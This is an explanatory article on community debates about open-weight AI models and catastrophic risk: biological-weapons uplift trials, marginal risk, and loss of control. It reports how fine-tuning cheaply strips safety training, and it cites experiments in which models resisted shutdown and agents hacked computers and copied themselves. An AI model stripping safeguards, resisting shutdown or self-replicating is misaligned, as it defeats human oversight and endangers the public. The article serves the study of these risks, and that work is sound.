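# Rationalist and effective altruist debates over open-weight AI models and catastrophic risk

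## Open weights, and the case Palisade Research made against releasing them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well. The weights determine how the model responds to a user. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Since 2023, writers on the internet forums LessWrong and the EA Forum have argued over whether publishing the weights of capable models makes a catastrophe more likely.

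LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a discussion site about careful reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people write on both, and many of them think AI could cause human extinction. Roughly, they reason that companies are trying to build systems better than people at nearly all intellectual work, that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably share its makers' aims, and that a system with other aims could defeat attempts to stop it. They use the term "loss of control" for AI systems acting against human wishes in a way that humans cannot stop or reverse. Someone who takes this risk seriously will worry less about the model a company published last month than about companies continuing to publish models until they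 are far stronger.

### What a downloader can do

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and train further. Posts from 2023 and 2024 often say "open source" instead. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses that term more strictly, only for releases that include the training data and code, which Meta's Llama models and most of their successors lack. The argument about catastrophe concerns the weights, because a person who has them can run the model without the training data or code.

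Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. As Time reported in July 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell access this way, which lets them monitor use of their models and bar people who misuse them. They can also filter out dangerous questions and answers, and change a model after launch. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

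OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) drew this comparison, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A downloader runs the model on a private machine, where nobody else sees the questions. Any filter that came with the model is a separate program that the downloader can switch off. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a small set of new examples, and pass the result to others. If the developer later regrets the release, it can take down only its own copy.

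Most of these freedoms have ordinary uses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American explained that publishing the weights would let other organisations host and adapt the model themselves.

Licences do little to restrain this. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* found no public case of Meta enforcing its terms of use, and reports that the company did not answer when asked how it enforced them.

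### From the Llama leak to Palisade's finding

Meta drew public attention to the question in February 2023, when it gave the weights of LLaMA, later known as Llama 1, to researchers who applied for them. Within a couple of weeks someone had leaked the weights, and the most capable language model with publicly available weights was on computers all over the world. Jeffrey Ladish, who gives this account in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, thought the leak was predictable once thousands of people had access, and guessed that Meta had expected it. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

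In July 2023 Meta chose to publish Llama 2. This time it included chat versions that had gone through extensive safety training, a late stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Ladish thought Meta had done "a pretty decent job" of it.

Ladish helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, a closed laboratory, before starting Palisade Research. The nonprofit studies how well AI systems can hack and whether people can keep control of the most capable ones. In October 2023 it reported that a small team had removed the refusals from Llama 2's chat models for less than $200 per model.

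Ladish told Filan that most AI researchers would have guessed this result, though nobody had tested it when the project began. It surprised some of the people who saw the work in Congress and the White House, who had not known that anyone could remove the safeguards from a published model, let alone cheaply. The paper recommended that developers address this threat when deciding whether to publish weights, but it did not ask them to stop publishing.

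### The argument, step by step

The interview with Filan covers a good deal of other ground, mostly computer security, but it contains an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Safety training hides a model's dangerous abilities and does not erase them.
2. Whoever has the weights can undo the safety training.
3. Future models will have more dangerous abilities than present ones.
4. So developers should, at some point, stop releasing weights.

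The first premise rests on the order in which developers train a model. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, some of it vile or dangerous, and only afterwards learns to decline certain requests. Ladish thinks this later stage doesn't remove the earlier knowledge ("It's not unlearning"). Filan asked why Meta needed so much effort if refusal is such a thin layer that a handful of examples should be enough to create it. Ladish answered that refusal may be "shallow over a pretty large surface area", because a model has to learn to refuse in every language and every style of asking, and learning to refuse in one doesn't transfer well to others. He said he did not understand the mechanism. Casper and colleagues, reviewing later work, also report that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once the model has learned it.

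On the second premise, clever prompts can get harmful answers from closed models as well as open ones. But the developer of a closed model can then close the user's account and repair the weakness, which the developer of an open model cannot do. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a more recent LessWrong post, bases its case on this difference.

Users who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its refusals without noticing, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Many others remove safeguards deliberately. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that people had fine-tuned about 7,000 of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, specifically to lack safeguards. Altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This harm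 is serious and already happening, but it is not the kind of catastrophe that the forum debate is about.

The third premise is a forecast. Ladish's argument depended on it because he did not claim that Llama 2 was dangerous. He said the model would answer anything once its refusals were removed, but "it's just not that smart", so it was not much help for most harmful purposes. Zuckerberg had made a similar point, that people could already find such material on the internet, at a 2023 Senate forum on AI where the technology critic Tristan Harris raised Palisade's work. Ladish agreed with him about the present but wanted to talk about future systems.

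Ladish was most confident that AI would make progress in hacking, because a break-in requires only knowledge and a computer, and an attacker can quickly and cheaply tell whether an attempt worked. He was less certain about progress in biology, where experiments are slow and costly. He also expected AI to help defenders, and said he did not know which side would gain more. He thought much would depend on how fast companies could fix the flaws that AI found, and that makers of cheap internet-connected devices would be slow to do so.

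This forecast has held up well. In 2025 Palisade Research entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in an elite hacking competition, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. In 2026 *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many people in this community read, described AI systems as "maybe superhuman" at hacking. GPT-5 is a closed model and was then a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Its result indicates what open-weight models may be able to do only after a lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months.

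Ladish was least specific about his conclusion, and he named no level of ability at which a developer should keep its weights private. He wanted governments to decide on red lines, meaning abilities that would oblige developers to work differently once an AI system had them. His example was a system that could build a successor more than twice as good without human help. He proposed that leading researchers meet to argue about where the lines should go, and he wanted to include Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whom he expected to disagree with him. Ladish thought the time for different rules had already come, but the rules he had in mind concerned how the leading laboratories should operate, under tight security and close reporting to government.

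Keeping weights private also helps only if nobody steals them. In April 2024, Ladish rated the leading AI companies' security between levels two and three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level three can hold off most criminal groups, and one at level five can hold off the most capable states. By that estimate, a determined government could have stolen a closed model, but an ordinary criminal could not.

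### Where the disagreement starts

Few people in the community dispute the first two premises. Casper and 21 colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and researchers from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The Transformer writer who called Meta's safeguards a fiction added that the benefits of releasing weights might still outweigh the downsides.

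That position is consistent. The first two premises establish that publishing a model gives everyone all of its capabilities. How much harm follows depends on what people could already do, and "at some point" is compatible with publishing every model that existed when Ladish spoke.

The missing quantity is usually called marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, asked the US government to judge open models by it, and defined it as the risk these models add to what closed models and older tools, such as search engines, already pose. Ladish fully accepted this standard. He said it does not matter if a dangerous fact takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama, and that researchers should look for harm people could not otherwise do, or could do only with much more trouble.

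Researchers can measure part of this by giving one group of people the internet and their usual tools, giving a second group the same things plus the model, and comparing how far each gets with a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for one. The second group's improvement over the first is called the model's uplift. Ladish planned such comparisons for hacking and knew that RAND was making them for biology.

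The concession weakens the argument considerably. Until 2024, the demonstrations mostly showed that a model stripped of its safeguards will answer forbidden questions, which proves nothing about marginal risk. The marginal-risk standard also has a problem, because earlier open models count as part of what people already have. Once one developer has published a model with a dangerous ability, the next developer to publish a similar one adds almost no marginal risk. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass the test while the total risk climbs. Anyone who relies on marginal risk therefore has to say which baseline they mean.

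Ladish instead complained that the Stanford researchers, whose work he praised, had left out the possibility that published weights would help someone build an AI beyond human control. He considered this "the most important part".

Replies from within the community mostly dispute the step from the third premise to the fourth. Some writers find the evidence that open models help would-be bioterrorists too weak to justify restrictions. Others think the greater danger comes from closed laboratories, whose strongest models the public never sees, and that misuse of open models would at least give early warning. A third group values open weights because so much safety research depends on them. Few of these writers would defend releasing every possible model, so the dispute is largely about where "some point" lies and who should decide that a model has reached it.

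### Whether any safeguard lasts

The first premise describes safety training as Meta practised it in 2023. It would not hold for a model that had never acquired the dangerous ability or had permanently lost it. Researchers have tried to produce both kinds of model.

One approach is to train the finished model to forget a subject or to resist later tampering. Developers of such methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues know of none that has lasted beyond several hundred steps when tested by other teams, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

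The more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper estimated in the 2025 talk that careful data selection makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. Kyle O'Brien and others published a leading example in 2025. Their filter used less than one per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The resulting model had far less knowledge of biological threats and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

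Even so, Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering training data is a real barrier. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether an attacker would struggle to find suitable training examples. A model ignorant of a subject can still use a scientific paper that someone gives it. Filtering also seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general dispositions, such as the readiness to refuse. In computer security, it may not be possible at all without crippling the model for defenders, who need the same knowledge as attackers.

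A related idea, alignment pretraining, adds texts about well-behaved AI systems to a model's initial training data, in the hope that good conduct will be more deeply ingrained than refusals added late in training. *The Open-Weight Problem*, from The Counterfactual, calls both this and data filtering promising but notes that researchers have tried them only at fairly small scale.

As of 2026, no one has shown a safeguard that reliably survives release. Existing safeguards make misuse harder in a few subjects, but nobody has measured well by how much. If data filtering matures, the first premise might no longer hold for a narrow field such as virology. Filtering seems unlikely to do the same for general skill at planning and programming, which is the main worry about loss of control, because customers want models to have that skill.

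Developers can at least test how their models behave after tampering before they release the weights, but few do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it first through its own service and watching how people use it while it can still decide not to release the weights.

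### What Palisade says now

Palisade has since turned to other questions. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, it described its purpose as reducing "civilization-scale risks from agentic AI systems", meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It listed first among the year's findings its experiments in which models resisted being shut down. It also warned that people might turn open-weight models into weapons designed to spread. This concern about autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help, led to Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026.

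In the same appeal, Palisade presents open weights as a research tool. It wants to know why models behave as they do, and for that it needs interpretability, the study of their internal workings. Researchers can use some interpretability techniques only inside an AI company or on an open-weight model. Palisade asked the companies to give outsiders more access. This could include white-box access, which lets chosen researchers inspect and modify a model's internals without the weights becoming public.

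Palisade states no position on whether developers should keep publishing weights, either in that appeal or in its list of publications up to February 2026. Ladish's widely reported warning of May 2026, which Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes, was about a rogue AI that copies itself to thousands of machines. The April 2024 interview, which does not define its red lines, is still the clearest statement of the case against open weights from anyone at Palisade.

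## Would open models help terrorists build biological weapons?

Much of the argument about marginal risk has concerned the possibility that someone could use a language model to help start a pandemic on purpose. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, partly because they might help people build biological weapons. That November a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, followed up every source the paper cited on biological weapons and asked whether its case was propaganda or science.

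1a3orn applied two tests to the sources. The substitution test is whether a model gives people information they could not easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, which applies the marginal-risk standard to knowledge. The blocker test is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks unrestricted. If practical work makes up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplies all the missing knowledge removes only the other 0.1 per cent.

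1a3orn argued that the sources met neither test. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer some harmful compounds, but anyone could find those compounds online. After outside experts spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would. 1a3orn thought this was the best evidence, but Anthropic had not published the data.

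Only one of the cited works reported an experiment on the question. The researchers, two of whom worked at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested possible pathogens and ways to obtain them. Other policy papers cited the experiment, although it could not show what the chatbots had added because no group tried the same task with a search engine.

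A second SecureBio study, which dealt with open weights directly, also had no comparison group using only the internet. At a hackathon, people with college or graduate-level biology asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 about obtaining a pandemic virus. One was the version Meta had released, and the other the researchers had modified to stop refusing requests and trained further on virology papers. The participants found several of the necessary steps but not all of them. After critics objected to the extra training, the researchers revised the paper to say that the model had learned nothing from it. 1a3orn pointed out that they reported no test of that claim either.

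### What the critics of the critique said

One of the hackathon study's authors conceded in the comments that, without a search-engine control, it "does not follow from the paper" that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed including such a control and decided against it. The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a model is more than a store of facts. On this view, a beginner in a laboratory constantly has questions that no textbook answers in quite the right form, and a good model can answer them in place of the senior colleague who normally would.

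1a3orn replied that closed models will do this too. Most questions a beginner asks are innocent (more than 80 per cent, by 1a3orn's guess), so an attacker could put them to a closed model without setting off any filter, and keeping weights private would protect very little. The reply has force, but it overlooks that a company can watch an account over time and block it, which nobody can do to someone running a downloaded model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). It described five cases (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026).

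Readers also defended Seger and colleagues. They quoted a footnote saying that the paper does not claim existing models are already too risky, and noted that it recommends assessing models before release and does not call for a ban. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between present and future models, but said Seger and colleagues had blurred it themselves by citing experiments on current models to support policies they wanted adopted soon. One co-author accepted the criticism of the biological literature as valid.

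The angriest part of the dispute was about money. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had given grants to SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several others in the chain of citations. 1a3orn suggested that it might have paid for studies good enough to cite in a footnote in support of a conclusion already reached. An employee of another organisation it funds could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Others pointed out that it had also funded research which found AI to be a minor contributor to biological risk. These replies make deliberate propaganda unlikely, but they don't explain why so many people cited an experiment that could not have produced the opposite result.

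A SecureBio employee offered a different explanation: researchers in this field withhold their most convincing evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. 1a3orn accepted that this happens, but replied that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning it makes public. Neither side had a solution other than better experiments.

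### Whether existing textbooks make a release safe

Daniel Filan questioned the substitution test in the same month. Defenders of open weights often argue that a published model would teach people biology, as teachers and textbooks already do, and that nobody wants to ban those. Filan replied that this assumes costs and benefits grow in proportion as more people learn, which may not be true. Each new biologist might add the same small amount to medicine, while each also carries a tiny chance of causing a pandemic that wipes out everything the others achieved.

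In the comments Filan put numbers on this. Suppose each person who learns produces a benefit of 2 with probability 0.99 and a disaster worth −100 with probability 0.01, and that a single disaster cancels all the benefits. One person has an expected value of 2 × 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = 0.98, which is positive. For *K* people the expected value is

2*K* × 0.99^*K* − 100 × (1 − 0.99^*K*).

This rises until *K* is about 50, falls below zero at 125, and is very close to −100 for a thousand people. So it can be right to let some people learn a subject and wrong to teach it to everyone.

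The numbers are invented, and Filan did not claim to know where the real turning point lies. But the argument does show that a model could be dangerous even if everything it teaches is already in textbooks, because it could make that knowledge far easier to use for a large number of people. The argument does not address the blocker test, because if handling the material is what stops people, teaching a million beginners well would not get them past that step.

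### What the controlled trials found

Researchers have since run many of the comparisons missing in 2023, but nearly all the evidence comes from closed models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited Anthropic with one trial and six other companies with none, including Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which publish weights. Meta has said it ran a trial for Llama 4 but gave no results. Open models catch up with closed ones after some months, so the trials are still a fair guide to what people will later be able to download.

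SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the most recent independent assessment, evaluated OpenAI's November 2026 model without human participants. It found the model highly capable in biology but found no distinct improvement over its predecessors. An early version, with the outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening. OpenAI corrected this before launch.

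Anthropic ran two human trials of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026. The participants were biologists with doctorate-level training and no weapons experience. In the first trial they wrote protocols for a hard virology task, and those who had the model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for people with only the internet. The Mythos users' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside digest of the company's report. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. The older Opus did better than the newer one, which suggests that a difference of one failure means little. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, reports that participants in the second trial planned a catastrophe, and that expert graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's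 help and could credibly be carried out.

As a precaution, Anthropic nonetheless treats several of its models, including the later Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical training, though the published trials do not demonstrate that they can.

In February 2026 researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the underlying accuracy rates were 17 per cent with the models and 5 per cent without. The novices with models also did worse than the models alone, so they were not using the models to full effect.

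The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a similar result for written laboratory protocols. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so the AI group was less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be right only if success were rare. The institute also says that novices have succeeded at hard practical tasks in its internal studies, but it has published little about them.

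Written tests can indicate whether a model could stand in for an expert, but finding out whether it helps beginners do laboratory work requires putting them in a laboratory. The largest public trial of this kind took place between June and August 2025. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published an author's explanation of why the trial was run. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner at the bench.

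*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

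The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, but not with the large gains seen on paper. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

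Many readers took this as support for the blocker argument, since beginners seemed to lack practical skill that no chatbot could give them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. In one of the harder tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, often on a model's advice. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

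The 41 per cent is best read as an upper limit, because people who recognised bad advice probably also had better manual skills. Still, some of the apparent lack of skill was due to missing correct information, which later models can supply. No one has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so its result is a poor guide to the present.

Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio dispute the blocker argument more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down. They distinguish routine skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the expert judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only routine skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this. More than half of each group completed the most basic of the three core tasks, but about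 94 per cent of participants failed to complete all three in eight weeks of roughly half-time work.

Earlier trials were smaller or used weaker models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees new to laboratory work, half of whom had OpenAI's o1 model. It found some benefit but could not distinguish it from chance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 on 50 experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. In the same year, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, though its participants used public models that often refused to help. Ladish and the SecureBio author had both been waiting for the RAND trial, which supported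 1a3orn's position on the models of 2023.

None of the laboratory trials has tested people with some training. Several forum writers consider these people the greater danger because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Anthropic announced in 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Shortly afterwards, in June, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that if models as capable as Opus 4 had open weights, there would be about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models existed.

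The expected number of deaths is an average over possibilities, and in most years the actual number would be zero. Nearly all of the total comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt took to have killed about 30 million people. He put the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require either an added chance of about 0.33 per cent a year or, at 0.1 per cent, an average of about 100 million deaths per pandemic. Greenblatt stressed that the worst pandemics would be far deadlier than the typical one, which may account for the gap, but he did not show the calculation. He said his figure was close to what experts in the field believed. One commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low and asked where it came from.

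Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which put the cost of 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To justify that cost on economic grounds alone, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would as closed products, and he doubted that they would. He still thought that such releases probably did more good than harm, because they reduced the risk of losing control of later systems.

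When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two months later, Greenblatt guessed that the release would kill about 2,000 people in expectation. He gave it a 25 per cent chance of having crossed OpenAI's own threshold for high biological risk. That chance alone would only reduce the earlier estimate of 100,000 to 25,000, so most of the reduction must have some other source. Competition explains part of it, as he noted that the figure would be higher if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models. This illustrates the baseline problem, because a series of releases could each add 2,000 expected deaths to a total many times larger. Another commenter thought the model did well on benchmarks and badly at everything else, and put its risk near zero. Greenblatt found that plausible.

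We will not soon learn from experience whether the larger estimate is right, because even if the added chance were 0.33 per cent a year, a century would pass without such a pandemic about 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offer a rough check. Forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. On that view, even a fivefold uplift only doubles the existing risk, so the number of deaths depends on how high that risk was to begin with.

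### How many people would try

Greenblatt said the biggest uncertainty in his estimate was the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists, and the best-known objection is that there are hardly any. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. One forum commenter recalled a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers for ideas for cheap and devastating terrorist attacks. Readers came up with many, but terrorists have used almost none of them.

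If so few people who already have the skill have a motive to use it in an attack, that lack of motive may be what protects everyone. Jia and colleagues' evidence that basic laboratory skill is common strengthens this objection. But the record of trained biologists is weak evidence about everyone else. Years of study may screen out impulsive and violent people, and they lead to careers that people do not want to throw away. A capable model would extend the ability to people without that training. Transformer describes the typical American mass shooter as a man in his thirties with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon if he could.

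The screening is also imperfect. A commenter on Filan's post suggested that anyone able to engineer a pandemic could have a comfortable life instead. Another replied that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, recruited largely from top universities.

Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers lowers the risk substantially and said his estimate already allowed for it. But he worried that the shortage might not last, because heavy news coverage of a few early attacks could lead people to imitate AI-assisted bioterrorism, as they do mass shootings.

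## Loss of control, and whether the lead of closed models protects against it

Few people want to start a pandemic, but that offers little reassurance about loss of control of an AI system, which could happen without anyone wanting it. Ladish told Filan that even people in his own community often leave this risk out when they discuss open weights. Ransomware criminals have a plain motive, so their use of AI is fairly easy to predict. But loss of control involves systems that nobody has built yet, and people find it awkward to bring up.

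Open weights could contribute to a loss of control if people built something more dangerous out of a published model, or if a published model copied itself from computer to computer until nobody could shut it down.

### Building on published weights

Ladish worried mainly that if companies kept publishing stronger models, someone might eventually use one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They might make the model part of the AGI, or take it apart to learn how to make one. The AGI might then improve itself repeatedly.

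Ladish expected competition to make the builders careless. Safeguards that keep a powerful system under control will probably also make it less useful, and this loss of usefulness is known as the alignment tax. A group that builds on someone else's weights is already behind, and it can catch up somewhat by removing the safeguards. Ladish did not fully believe this story because he doubted that fine-tuning would make an AGI safe in the first place, but he thought other kinds of safeguard might be just as easy to remove.

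He also raised the obvious question of why the frontier laboratories would not have built AGI first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the danger has shrunk since 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. He assumed then that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained one could become a frontier laboratory. AI turned out to depend on enormous computing power, and in his view people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it.

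That is true of training a new model from scratch, but some improvements are cheap. One LessWrong commenter pointed to a small open model that became competitive with frontier models at school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training. The same commenter called it "hilariously awful" at everything else, so the example shows that outsiders can improve a model in one subject, which is much easier than building AGI.

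### Models that copy themselves

In a May 2026 study of replication, Palisade Research instructed AI agents to break into other computers and start a working copy of a model there. An open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and a smaller but newer one in 33 per cent. The closed models in the study could not reach their own weights, so they had to install a copy of Qwen instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. A year earlier the best rate was about 6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

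The researchers had made the test machines easy to break into, and they told the agents which ones to attack. Outside the test, a rogue agent would have to find machines that were both badly defended and powerful enough to run it. Palisade's projection of 13,000 copies in twelve hours assumes an endless supply of equally weak targets, and Palisade calls it an upper limit. The study also tested only whether models can copy themselves when asked, so it doesn't show whether they would do it unasked. That gap matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can ask it to copy itself.

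In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that rogue AIs were a real concern, but he did not think they would gain much power by spreading across the internet. He was more worried about AIs that seize power from inside influential institutions. Ngo did not spell out his reasons, but one may be that a copy on a hijacked computer has to steal its computing power and stay hidden, while an AI at work in a ministry or laboratory receives computing power openly, along with access to secrets and people's trust. Palisade's success rates measure only whether copies can spread, not how much power they would gain by spreading.

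### Dickson's complaint about the plans

Andrew Dickson thought safety researchers had dismissed open models too quickly. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), he pointed out that nearly all research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to control it and will take at least basic precautions. Someone who downloads a model may take none, and a few people will hand it control to see what happens.

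In August 2024 Dickson had asked several leading researchers why they worried so little about losing control of open models. Most answered that dangerous behaviour would appear first in the laboratories' own models, which are more capable, and that the world would then have time to act before open models caught up. Dickson doubted this for four reasons. A laboratory that saw something alarming might not report it. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as alarming. Other companies might keep publishing weights anyway, and it would take only one to create the risk. And no government had committed to stopping them. He wanted people to look for alternatives to restrictions while there was time, because he expected restrictions to be nearly impossible to enforce worldwide.

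His second post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025), made the same complaint about forecasts. *AI 2027*, a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about how superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, uses the words "open source" once, in passing. Dickson asked why a model that terrifies its makers in early 2028 would not deserve a mention a year later, when, at the usual lag, anyone could download an equally capable one.

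Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a model a year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. By the time a dangerous model was public, governments would have far more capable systems, which would probably find anyone misusing the old one and would know how to limit the damage. He said twice that he was not confident of this. When Dickson asked for evidence, Kokotajlo referred him to the speed of progress that *AI 2027* itself forecasts, so his argument depends on that forecast being right. If progress is slower, a model one year behind will still be close to the best, and no system will be strong enough to make it harmless.

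### Marks's release protocol

Sam Marks had turned the idea of protection by stronger models into a policy in November 2023, in *Thoughts on open source AI*. He asked readers to imagine that the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one, and that people use the closed one throughout the economy to detect and stop attacks. He argued that "open sourcing models isn't the thing that kills us" if the closed model is trustworthy and the open one cannot do serious harm without the closed one catching it.

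The policy copies a custom in computer security. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software first tells those affected, gives them time to repair it (90 days in one well-known case involving Google), and only then publishes the details. Marks proposed four steps for a company that wants to publish a model:

1. Evaluators look for serious harms that the model would newly make possible. They may fine-tune it and combine it with the best closed model, as its future users will. They might find, for example, that it can write expert fraudulent emails to huge numbers of people.
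2. They disclose these abilities to the government, an independent monitor or the people at risk. Marks did not decide which.
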